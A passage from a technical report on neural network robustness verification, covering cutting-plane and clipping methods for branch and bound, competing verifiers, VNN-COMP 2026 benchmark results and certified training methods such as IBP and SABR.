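In the example, neuron 2 can be active only if neuron 1 is active. Let s₁ and s₂ be the switches from the mixed-integer encoding, which are 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it is not. Then s₂ ≤ s₁ for every input in the box. The triangle relaxation allows fractional switch values, including points that violate this inequality. Adding the inequality removes those points without removing any real behaviour of the network. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut.

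General-purpose solvers are good at finding cuts. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a mixed-integer solver, when given tight neuron ranges from α-CROWN, sometimes settled instances on which specialised verifiers timed out, and did so with very little splitting. The solver was slow because of how it computed bounds. Their method, GCP-CROWN, extends bound propagation to use any linear inequality over the inputs, outputs and switches of neurons in any layer. Each cut gets its own multiplier, tuned in the same way as β.

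In GCP-CROWN, Zhang and colleagues run the commercial solver CPLEX on the CPU and branch and bound on the GPU at the same time. CPLEX generates cuts in a separate process for each rival class, with its own splitting turned off. Because it works on the original, unsplit problem, its cuts are valid in every subproblem. Branch and bound starts immediately and adds new cuts after each round. Most verifiers process the subproblem with the worst bound first, but GCP-CROWN starts with the easiest, because the hard ones will benefit from cuts found later.

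GCP-CROWN settled every instance on the small CIFAR-10 network. It took 4 seconds on average and needed 2,581 cases, compared with 208,018 for β-CROWN. On a benchmark of 72 instances with CIFAR-10 residual networks, GCP-CROWN proved 63, compared with 58 for α,β-CROWN at the 2021 contest and 46 for the mixed-integer solver with α-CROWN's ranges.

GCP-CROWN doesn't scale to the larger residual networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, CPLEX could not solve even the first linear relaxation within 200 seconds. It therefore produced no cuts, and without cuts GCP-CROWN is the same as β-CROWN. Out of 200 instances for each dataset, both verifiers proved 119 on CIFAR-100, while on TinyImageNet GCP-CROWN proved 134 and β-CROWN 135.

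### Cuts from cases already proved

BICCOS, the method of Zhou, Brix and colleagues, obtains cuts without a solver. Suppose branch and bound has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. There is no counterexample in that case, so the rest of the search can rule it out with the cut s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1. In general, if the verifier has proved a case in which the neurons in a set P are active and those in a set N are inactive, the cut is

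$$\sum_{i\in P}s_i-\sum_{i\in N}s_i\;\le\;|P|-1 ,$$

where |P| is the number of neurons in P.

Such a cut is useless if taken directly from the search, because every other case in the same search tree differs from the proved one in the sign of at least one of these neurons and so already satisfies the cut. BICCOS avoids this problem in two ways.

BICCOS first tries to shorten the cut. A case may have ten splits when the proof needed only four. BICCOS scores each split by how much it improved the bound, drops low-scoring ones whose multipliers are zero, and recomputes the bound. If the bound is still positive, the shorter list gives a stronger cut that can also exclude parts of other cases. BICCOS also explores the tree breadth-first, because cases near the top have fewer splits and so give stronger cuts. The order makes no difference to β-CROWN, which has to settle every case anyway and shares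 no information between them.

The second way is to grow several shallow trees, each with different splits, before the main search begins. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others and may exclude something new there. After a few rounds, the verifier keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

With these additions, BICCOS proved 125 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and 140 of the 200 TinyImageNet instances. Shortening the cuts added 3 to 20 seconds on hard instances, and the extra trees added 2 to 10 seconds. This time is wasted on instances that β-CROWN would have proved immediately.

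Tests with parts of the method switched off suggest that most of the gain comes from the shortened cuts. Without the extra trees, the method already proved 125 cases on CIFAR-100 and 140 on TinyImageNet. Adding the trees lowered the CIFAR-100 count to 123 and left the TinyImageNet count unchanged. The extra trees raised verified accuracy from 52.0% to 52.5% on CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. An automatic setting, which can also use the solver's cuts on networks small enough for them, reached 54.5%.

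### Clipping: updating the ranges that splitting leaves behind

β-CROWN's bound of −0.78 in the case z₁ ≤ 0 is still too low because the upper line for h₂ relies on an old range. The verifier computed z₂ ≤ 5 for the whole box, before it split. Within this case z₂ never exceeds −3, so h₂ is always zero and the margin is exactly 2.

Existing implementations keep the old ranges after a split because recomputing them each time takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* offers two faster ways to update them. Both turn the split into a linear condition on the pixels, which is exact for a neuron in the first layer. For a deeper neuron, the verifier already has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the neuron's input z. If z ≤ 0, that function must also be at most zero, so imposing this condition never removes an input for which z ≤ 0.

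Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. In the example, the condition is x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at most 1, and since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ is at least 5/7. On this smaller box z₂ is at most −2.71, so h₂ is zero. The verifier has stored a linear function for each hidden neuron and only needs to minimise it again over the new box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report that this takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

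Complete clipping leaves the box unchanged and improves the range of one neuron at a time by minimising its linear function subject to the condition. With a single condition, this linear program in 3,072 variables reduces to choosing one multiplier. The bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of that multiplier, so the best value lies at a corner, which the verifier can find by sorting. In the example, this gives z₂ ≤ −3, the exact limit. With several conditions, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time and may not reach the best bound. In a test on an aircraft network, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the Gurobi solver took 2.47 seconds with about the same accuracy.

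Even so, updating every unstable neuron takes too long. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it reduced the average number of cases to 521 but took 36.5 seconds per instance. Updating only the 20 neurons with the highest splitting scores in each layer left an average of 640 cases but took 24.3 seconds.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues ran the methods on the same machine, using 200 instances per dataset. The times and numbers of cases in the table are averages over the instances each method proved.

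| Method | CIFAR-100 proved | Time | Cases | TinyImageNet proved | Time | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 119 | 8.15 s | 1,536 | 135 | 8.65 s | 831 |
| BICCOS | 121 | 8.75 s | 770 | 138 | 9.73 s | 498 |
| Clipping with β-CROWN | 126 | 6.59 s | 153 | 140 | 9.48 s | 188 |
| Clipping with BICCOS | 131 | 8.17 s | 122 | 144 | 10.48 s | 118 |
| Upper bound | 168 | | | 157 | | |

The upper bound is the largest number of instances that any verifier could prove. Cuts and clipping together settled 12 of the 49 CIFAR-100 instances and 9 of the 22 TinyImageNet instances that β-CROWN had left open within that bound. On the CIFAR-10 residual networks, the number of proofs rose from 60 to 64 out of 72.

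On CIFAR-100, the average number of cases fell by a factor of more than 12, but the number of proofs rose by only a tenth. The averages cover slightly different sets of instances, but one would expect this pattern if the work doubles with every level of splitting. If so, a twelvefold reduction allows only three or four more levels, and many of the open instances probably need more than that.

Small differences between papers are weak evidence that one verifier is better than another. Comparisons on one machine, like those in the table, are safer. BICCOS proved 125 and 140 instances in its own paper, but 121 and 138 when Zhou, Chavez and colleagues reran it. Its result on CNN-B-Adv fell from 54.5% to 51.0%, so clipping with BICCOS, at 51.5% in the later paper, scored below BICCOS alone in the earlier one. The two groups used different GPUs, which may explain the drops, but β-CROWN proved 119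 and 135 instances in both papers.

### Networks without ReLUs

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so zero is the natural place to split it. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid, and the softmax inside a Transformer, have no such point. GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles them, splits a neuron's range at a point s, into z ≤ s and z ≥ s. Each half then covers a narrower stretch of the curve, which two straight lines can enclose more tightly.

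Unlike with a ReLU, one split does not make the neuron exact, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron repeatedly. The search is also no longer guaranteed to end after covering a finite number of sign patterns.

Clipping still works here because it needs only a linear condition, wherever the split was. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tested it on a small vision Transformer with about 76,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs. Clipping raised the share of instances proved from 59% to 61%, and cut the average time from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds and the number of cases from 150 to 85. The network has far fewer parameters than CNN-7, so the result is weak evidence about Transformers of ordinary size.

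### Verifiers built on other ideas

The other tools in the contest also compute a set that contains every output the network can produce, and split the problem into cases when that set is too loose. They differ in the shape of the set and in how they manage the cases.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, builds on the SMT solvers that stalled on the early aircraft networks. It treats the sign of each ReLU's input as a true-or-false variable. A logic solver assigns signs, and a second component computes bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, the solver uses conflict-driven clause learning, recording the combination of signs as a clause so that it never tries that combination again.

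A learned clause carries much the same information as a BICCOS cut. Zhou, Brix and colleagues argue that the cut is more useful because it can also tighten bounds before the verifier splits on any of the neurons involved. A clause only prevents the solver from choosing certain signs. However, NeuralSAT needs no tuning for each benchmark, according to its developers in the report by Kaulen and colleagues.

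PyRAT and the Technical University of Munich's CORA use zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre point plus a list of shifts, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. The box of allowed images is a zonotope with one shift for each colour value. The verifier passes this zonotope through the network. Affine layers transform it exactly, and each unstable ReLU adds a new shift to cover the approximation error.

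With zonotopes, one forward pass gives the ranges of all neurons, so each layer doesn't need a separate backward pass. But a zonotope has to enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines, which are chosen before the neuron's effect on the margin is known. CROWN can give the lower line a different slope from the upper one and, because it works backwards, the sign of the neuron's coefficient is already known when the lines are chosen. PyRAT's developers emphasize floating-point soundness, which means that rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof. On large ReLU networks, PyRAT splits on neurons and uses a GPU. CORA splits on both inputs and neurons, and uses the property being verified to narrow down the region where counterexamples could still lie.

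PyRAT completed 68 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 49 on TinyImageNet in the 2024 contest, according to the results Zhou, Chavez and colleagues list. β-CROWN completed 119 and 135, though on different hardware.

The verifiers NNV and nnenum use star sets. A star set is like a zonotope whose factors must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Splitting is exact because the verifier adds the condition z₁ ≤ 0 to this list. β-CROWN instead needs a tuned multiplier to account for the condition. If the verifier splits every unstable ReLU, the star sets together contain exactly the network's possible outputs.

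Finding a neuron's range in a star set requires solving a linear program, which bound propagation was designed to avoid. NNV and nnenum therefore start with rougher methods. NNV tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and attempts the exact calculation only at the end. NNV's star-set methods and nnenum run only on the CPU. In 2025, nnenum did not enter the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet benchmarks.

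### New bounds in 2026

Some of the work published in 2026 keeps the search but changes how bounds are calculated. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) relaxes groups of neurons jointly, which is one way to get past the limit on how tight bounds from triangle relaxations can be. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) keeps α,β-CROWN's branch and bound and replaces only the calculation of each case's bound. The new calculation builds on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that can account for products of pairs of neuron values.

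On CIFAR-10 networks, this bound did better without any splitting than β-CROWN and BICCOS did with up to 150 seconds of splitting per instance. But the experiments limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's values, so the allowed changes form a ball. The perturbation radius in this report defines a box, which allows every value to change by the full amount at once. Bound propagation suits boxes and tends to be loose on balls, so the advantage may be much smaller on boxes, the usual setting for robustness questions.

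## How many benchmark questions can verifiers settle?

The annual contest VNN-COMP offers the fairest comparison of these verifiers because the organisers run every tool themselves on machines of equal cost. In 2026, the best tools settled 80% of the questions about CIFAR-100 networks and 89% of those about a TinyImageNet network. These percentages apply to a selected set of images and are much higher than the networks' verified accuracy.

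### The rules

Thirteen tools competed in the seventh contest, held in Lisbon in July 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, each team could choose one of three Amazon cloud machines. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and a GPU with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Ten tools ran on the machine with the 24-gigabyte GPU.

The proposer of a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and the limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours. The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start and adjust for it. They give no bonus for speed.

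A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score only when the answer has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025, NeuralSAT gave 112 correct answers and four wrong ones, so it lost 600 of its 1,120 points.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and add up each tool's scores across benchmarks. A score of 100 on a benchmark therefore means that no other tool did better, even if many questions remain open. A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so errors there cannot reduce a tool's score on another.

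Nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on that image. If the counterexample is valid, any tool that reported a proof is penalised. A false proof therefore goes unpunished unless another tool finds a counterexample.

In 2026 the organisers made this check stricter. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the allowed changes, so a robust instance could be refuted and two opposite answers might both count as correct. Now the image must lie exactly within the allowed changes. The organisers still tolerate an error of 0.0001 in the network's outputs, because different programs round differently. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns full points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof.

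### Results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet in 2026

The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses two residual networks and the TinyImageNet benchmark uses one. Each network has between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, 17 or 19 convolutional layers, and two linear layers. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Each benchmark has 200 instances, with a time limit of 100 seconds per instance.

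In the table, "refuted" means that the tool found a valid counterexample, and "settled" is the share of the 200 instances that it proved or refuted.

| Tool | CIFAR-100 proved | Refuted | Settled | TinyImageNet proved | Refuted | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 79.0% | 139 | 39 | 89.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 68.5% | 100 | 36 | 68.0% |
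| Bright | 89 | 33 | 61.0% | 104 | 36 | 70.0% |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 59.5% | 75 | 35 | 55.0% |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 52.5% | 80 | 10 | 45.0% |
| ACT | 35 | 14 | 24.5% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 16.5% | 0 | 35 | 17.5% |
| n2v | 0 | 32 | 16.0% | 0 | 35 | 17.5% |

CORA also entered both benchmarks but settled no questions on either. NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some of its results may not be strict proofs.

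Vibecheck came second overall, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months by directing Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to write the program. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a mixed-integer solver and branch and bound on a GPU. Most of these techniques were already well known, so its result suggests that a new team can now catch up with the leading verifier quickly, at least on these benchmarks.

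The stronger tools differed almost entirely in how many instances they proved. Five tools, including the deliberately minimal SuperSimple, each refuted 33 CIFAR-100 instances. SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU and found each counterexample within about three seconds. A tool could therefore settle one CIFAR-100 instance in six without proving anything.

Leaving out the refuted instances gives a better measure of how well a verifier proves robustness. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the remaining 167 instances, or 76%, and left 40 open. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck proved 139 of 161, or 86%, and left 22 open. Some of the open instances may have counterexamples that no tool found.

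A somewhat longer time limit would probably not help much, judging by the running times. Vibecheck completed nearly all of its CIFAR-100 proofs in under 50 seconds, half the time allowed. Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs on one of the two networks took almost exactly 19 seconds, which looks more like a fixed sequence of preparatory steps than a long search. If the work doubles with each level of splitting, as the previous section suggested, doubling the time limit allows only one more level.

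### What 80% settled means

The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, filtered the test images rather than drawing them at random. It removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust, because those would have been too easy. It kept only a small number of images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 instances, to catch tools that report false proofs. For most of the remaining images, CROWN could not prove robustness and an attack could not find a counterexample.

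According to figures from the 2022 contest, CROWN and the attack together left 8.34% of the TinyImageNet test images undecided. If the benchmark is a fair sample of those images, Vibecheck, with its 86% success rate, would settle another 7.2% of the full test set. This would raise verified accuracy from 13.51% to about 20.7%, close to the 21.85% upper bound set by the attack.

The same calculation for the two CIFAR-100 networks combined gives a verified accuracy of about 37%. CROWN alone reached about 29%, and the ceiling is about 40%. These estimates are rough because they assume that the selection introduced no other bias and that the contest still uses the same networks and radius. But they show that the two measures differ widely, since a verifier can settle 89% of the TinyImageNet benchmark although the network is provably right on only about one test image in five.

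The team also used CROWN's bounds to train the networks, which makes a network easier to verify. A residual network of the same size with ordinary training would probably have many more unstable ReLUs, so these scores can't be used to predict how many questions a verifier could settle about it.

### A benchmark of questions that take a long time

The 2026 contest added a benchmark built from the six CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers on which Kaulen had tested α,β-CROWN. These are CNN-7 networks and wider versions of them, all without residual shortcuts. For each network, Kaulen drew questions according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them: two that took less than 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which the verifier ran out of time.

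α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the resulting 60 questions, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple proved nothing but found 11 counterexamples, as many as each of the two leading tools.

All the tools together settled only 39 questions, one more than α,β-CROWN alone. The extra one was a counterexample that Vibecheck found in about four seconds. The gain was this small even though 18 of the questions were selected because α,β-CROWN had failed on them, which could have put it at a disadvantage against tools with different strengths. The verifiers seem to struggle with much the same questions, as one would expect if most of them rely on similar bounds.

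The verifiers did differ in speed. NeuralSAT proved some instances in 14 seconds that took α,β-CROWN nearly 70, but it could not prove others at all. Running several verifiers side by side would therefore save time on some questions, but on this evidence it would settle few additional ones.

### Transformers and fully connected networks

The contest also includes two vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which divide the image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the TinyImageNet network. Their proposers simplified the architecture to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of the test images correctly.

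The benchmark has 200 instances at a radius of 1/255, again with a limit of 100 seconds each. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of them in 2025 and 123 in 2026. In 2026 Vibecheck proved 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. Even the best of these tools left more than a third of the instances unsettled, although the networks are far smaller than the residual ones. The softmax and the products of varying quantities inside a transformer are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

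ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200, but until someone confirms them independently, 123 is the safer figure for what verifiers can do on this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues do not explain ACT's result. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which a strong attack, run from 1,000 random starting points per image, found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong results on other benchmarks, and it proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100.

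The CORA team's benchmark consists of fully connected networks with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons each, trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST digits and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The team set a time limit of 30 seconds per instance to encourage fast verification. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 152 of the 180 instances, or 84.4%.

The two winning tools settled 152 of the 180 instances, a higher share than on CIFAR-100, but mostly by finding counterexamples. They refuted 127 instances and proved only 25 of the remaining 53. SuperSimple settled 147, almost as many as the winners. Kaulen built it partly to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer separate good verifiers from simple ones. Most of this benchmark now seems to be that easy, although the 28 open instances are still a challenge.

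### Why a network with 138 million parameters can score 18 out of 18

The largest image classifier in the contest is VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and classifies full-size ImageNet pictures. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. These results do not show that VGG-16 is easier to verify than a residual network with 3.6 million parameters.

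In some questions, every value in the image can change, but many are much narrower. The narrowest allow changes to only one pixel, which is three of the 150,528 inputs.

VGG-16's first convolutional layer uses 3 × 3 filters to compute 64 values at each of 224 × 224 positions. Changing one pixel can therefore affect only nine positions, or 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's roughly 3.2 million neurons. The affected area widens in later layers, but most early ReLUs stay fixed, so the verifier has far fewer unstable ones to handle.

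The time limits are also generous. The benchmark allows six hours for only 18 instances, an average of 20 minutes each, compared with 100 seconds on CIFAR-100. Still, the result shows that the best tools can load a network of this size and compute bounds for it within the memory of one GPU. Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the changes are in the questions where every pixel may change, so the 18 proofs cannot be compared with robustness at 1/255.

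### How much have the scores improved?

Kaulen and colleagues report on the 2025 contest, which used benchmarks with the same names and limits. Each entry in the table below gives the number of proofs followed by the number of counterexamples.

| Tool | TinyImageNet 2025 | TinyImageNet 2026 | CIFAR-100 2025 | CIFAR-100 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 137 + 38 | 139 + 38 | 100 + 29 | 127 + 33 |
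| NeuralSAT | 116 + 37 | 100 + 36 | 87 + 25 | 104 + 33 |
| PyRAT | 68 + 35 | 75 + 35 | 61 + 25 | 88 + 31 |

The share of benchmark questions that α,β-CROWN settled rose from 87.5% to 88.5% on TinyImageNet and from 64.5% to 80.0% on CIFAR-100. CORA found five counterexamples on TinyImageNet in 2025 and none a year later.

Probably only part of the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from better verifiers. On its website, VNN-COMP asks anyone who proposes a benchmark to generate its instances from a random seed, so a benchmark with the same name can contain different images each year. With a fresh draw of 200 images, chance alone could easily move a score by three or four percentage points. That is enough to explain the change on TinyImageNet, but not all of the gain on CIFAR-100.

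Both contest reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, and it ran on the same type of machine in both years. The number of instances it proved still rose by 17 on CIFAR-100 and fell by 16 on TinyImageNet. Unless one of the reports lists the wrong version, these changes must come from the choice of images or the way the organisers ran the tools.

Subtracting NeuralSAT's 17 extra proofs from α,β-CROWN's 27 would leave about ten that reflect a better verifier. One tool is weak evidence for such a correction, but other results support it. In tests by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, β-CROWN alone proved 119 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances. The full α,β-CROWN system, with more recent methods available, proved only 100 in the 2025 contest. The 2025 score was therefore unusually low, and some of the rise in 2026 was a recovery.

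PyRAT's 2025 and 2026 results should be compared cautiously, because its team chose the machine without a GPU in 2025 and one with a GPU in 2026. Its proofs on CIFAR-100 went from 68 in 2024 to 61 in 2025 and 88 in 2026, while those on TinyImageNet rose from 49 to 68 and then 75. The larger of the two TinyImageNet increases came between 2024 and 2025, before the change of machine.

Comparing scores back to 2022 is harder still, because a tool's overall contest score in 2022 measured something different from its score in 2026. The original CIFAR-100 benchmark had four networks, and the α,β-CROWN team kept only two of them for the version used since 2024. The organisers have also raised the penalty for wrong answers since 2022 and abolished the speed bonus from 2025.

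The longer trend is clearer in tests that run old and new methods on the same questions and the same machine. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues ran such tests on β-CROWN, from 2021, and on clipping combined with BICCOS, from 2025. After four years of work on cuts and clipping, the newer method produced only 12 more proofs on 200 CIFAR-100 questions and 9 more on 200 TinyImageNet questions.

These gains are small partly because the older method had already proved most of the provable instances, especially on TinyImageNet. As verifiers settle more of that benchmark, it becomes less useful for measuring progress. The two leading tools proved the same number of instances there in 2026, and a single counterexample decided first place.

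## How much does it help to train the network for verification?

Certified training makes a network's robustness easier to prove. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, it raises verified accuracy from close to zero to about 66% and lowers clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points. At 8/255, verified accuracy reaches only about 35%, and clean accuracy falls by about 34 points.

### Why ordinary networks resist proof

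Ordinary training optimizes a network only for its answers on the training images. It does not keep the scores steady when the pixels change, so an attack with a perturbation of 2/255 or 8/255 usually finds a counterexample, which rules out a proof of robustness.

Adversarial training attacks each training image and teaches the network to classify the altered version correctly. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (*CTBENCH*, 2024) used it to train CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional classifier, with perturbations of up to 2/255. The network correctly classified 88.67% of CIFAR-10 test images when they were unaltered and 72.41% under attack. But a branch-and-bound verifier called MN-BaB, with 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness on any of the first ten test images.

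With a sample of only ten images, a verifier that succeeds on one image in five would still fail on all ten about 11% of the time. But MN-BaB also failed on all ten at 8/255, on TinyImageNet, and on networks from a second adversarial method, so the share of images it can verify is probably very small. Part of the problem is the size of CNN-7. CNN-B-Adv, a smaller adversarially trained network, reached a verified accuracy above 50% in the BICCOS experiments.

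### Training on a bound

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when its answers are bad. If mᵢ is the margin over rival class i, the usual loss for a classifier, called cross-entropy, is

$$L(m)=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_i e^{-m_i}\Bigr).$$

It is close to zero when every margin is large and positive.

To train for robustness, one would like to use the loss at the worst allowed image, but finding that image is as hard as verification. An attack finds a bad image that may not be the worst, so its loss can only be too low. Lower bounds on the margins give a loss that can only be too high:

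$$L_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;L_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;L_{\text{bound}} .$$

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss, and the simplest kind of certified training minimises the loss computed from a lower bound on the margin. In the first two-neuron network, the smallest margin was 0.5 and interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −1.5. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.47, and the loss computed from the bound is 1.70.

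Interval bound propagation (IBP) is interval arithmetic used in this way. It stores the range of each neuron as a centre c and a half-width r. An affine layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

$$c' = Wc+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the range. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, so it is fast enough to repeat for every training image.

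Training on the bound changes the network so that the bound becomes tighter. Suppose the two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂), where w was 1 in the original example. The interval bound on the margin is then 0.5 − 2w. Training would shrink w, and at w = 0.2 the bound is 0.1, which proves robustness. The true smallest margin is 0.5 in both cases, so the network is easier to verify but no more robust. It also responds less to x₂, which lowers accuracy if x₂ helped to distinguish the classes.

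At the start of training, the intervals are too wide to be useful, so IBP begins with a radius of zero and increases it gradually. The first version needed hundreds of passes through the training images for this gradual increase. Later work shortened the process with better starting weights and an extra penalty that keeps the intervals from becoming too wide.

### Mixing a bound with an attack

Training with IBP greatly reduces clean accuracy, so newer methods combine it with an attack. SABR attacks the image, then applies IBP only to a small box around the result. The half-width of this box is λ times the radius, and SABR moves the box inwards if it would extend beyond the allowed region. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training.

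Suppose the attack on the original two-neuron network finds the worst point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, and λ is 0.1. The small box has x₁ between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval bound on the margin is 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.55. This is much closer to the true worst-case loss of 0.47 than IBP's 1.70. In general, the worst image may lie outside the small box, so SABR's loss can be too low. This does not make later proofs unsound, because the verifier checks the trained network over the whole region.

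*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* proposes three simpler mixtures, each controlled by a number α between 0 and 1. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{bound}} .$$

CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes the loss, and Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{CC}}=L\bigl((1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,m_{\text{bound}}\bigr),\qquad L_{\text{Exp}}=L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;L_{\text{bound}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

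With α = 0.5, the example gives losses of 1.09 for MTL-IBP, 0.97 for CC-IBP and 0.90 for Exp-IBP.

The paper's hypothesis is that the exact formula matters less than being able to move smoothly between the attack loss and the IBP loss. In its experiments, all three mixtures and SABR performed about equally well on TinyImageNet after careful tuning. The best weight on the IBP loss, α, depends strongly on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, it was about 0.5 at 8/255 but between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255. Even such a small weight can matter, because the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with depth and can make the IBP loss very large.

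### Why looser bounds can train better

Training with tighter bounds does not always produce a network with higher verified accuracy. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN's tighter linear bounds for the final margins. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network reached 32.59% verified accuracy, compared with 35.28% for their IBP network.

Mao and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute this to the shape of the loss. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, which works best if the loss changes smoothly with the weights. A common rule gives CROWN's lower line a slope of 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in a weight can therefore flip the slope and make the bound jump. Interval bounds don't jump like this. Their looseness also matters less than it seems, because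 a network trained on intervals adapts until the interval bounds are nearly exact.

At smaller radii, however, the tighter bounds did better. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned both methods thoroughly at 2/255. CROWN-IBP reached 60.94% verified accuracy, compared with 55.99% for IBP, and its clean accuracy was 7 points higher. One CROWN-IBP setting determines how much weight the CROWN bounds keep at the end of training. High values worked best at 2/255, while 8/255 required values near zero, which leave almost pure interval bounds.

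A training loss closer to the true worst case does not always produce a better network. *Expressive Losses* estimated the worst-case loss on 100 CIFAR-10 images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin. The networks with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss were not necessarily those whose training loss came closest to this estimate. The better networks had a training loss above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The sample is small, but the result is evidence against the common assumption that a good training loss should approximate the worst case as closely as possible.

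### Fewer unstable neurons

Certified training helps the verifier mainly by making more neurons stable, which reduces the number of cases that branch and bound may have to consider. To estimate how many neurons are unstable, Mao and colleagues applied 50 random changes to each image and counted the neurons whose sign flipped. On MNIST digits at a radius of 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial method. Random sampling can miss unstable neurons, but on certified networks the count came close to the upper bound from interval arithmetic. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

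Training can make a neuron stable by switching it off permanently, but the neuron then no longer helps to distinguish the classes. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training keeps more neurons active as the radius grows, but none of the certified methods does. This may be one reason clean accuracy falls so far at 8/255. It cannot be the only reason, because on MNIST at 0.1, MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and was still more accurate.

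Training a network for verification leaves few enough unstable neurons that a verifier can also be used for other tasks, such as computing explanations. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban compute their largest explanations on certified networks.

### What the best networks achieve

Kaulen and colleagues provide the most recent comparison of several methods under equal conditions. They did 300 training runs for each method and benchmark, with an automatic search over settings such as the learning rate, the length of training and α. For each method, they then kept the networks that no other network beat on both clean and verified accuracy. They used the CNN-7 architecture throughout and verified the networks using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

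Each entry in the table gives clean accuracy and then verified accuracy, in percent. The table shows whichever of the two configurations listed for each method has the higher verified accuracy. The first two rows come from Mao and colleagues. The last row describes the standard-width networks that Kaulen trained for the 2026 contest, whose results Ladner and colleagues report with the same verifier and time limit.

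| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27 / not tested | 91.27 / not tested | 47.96 / not tested |
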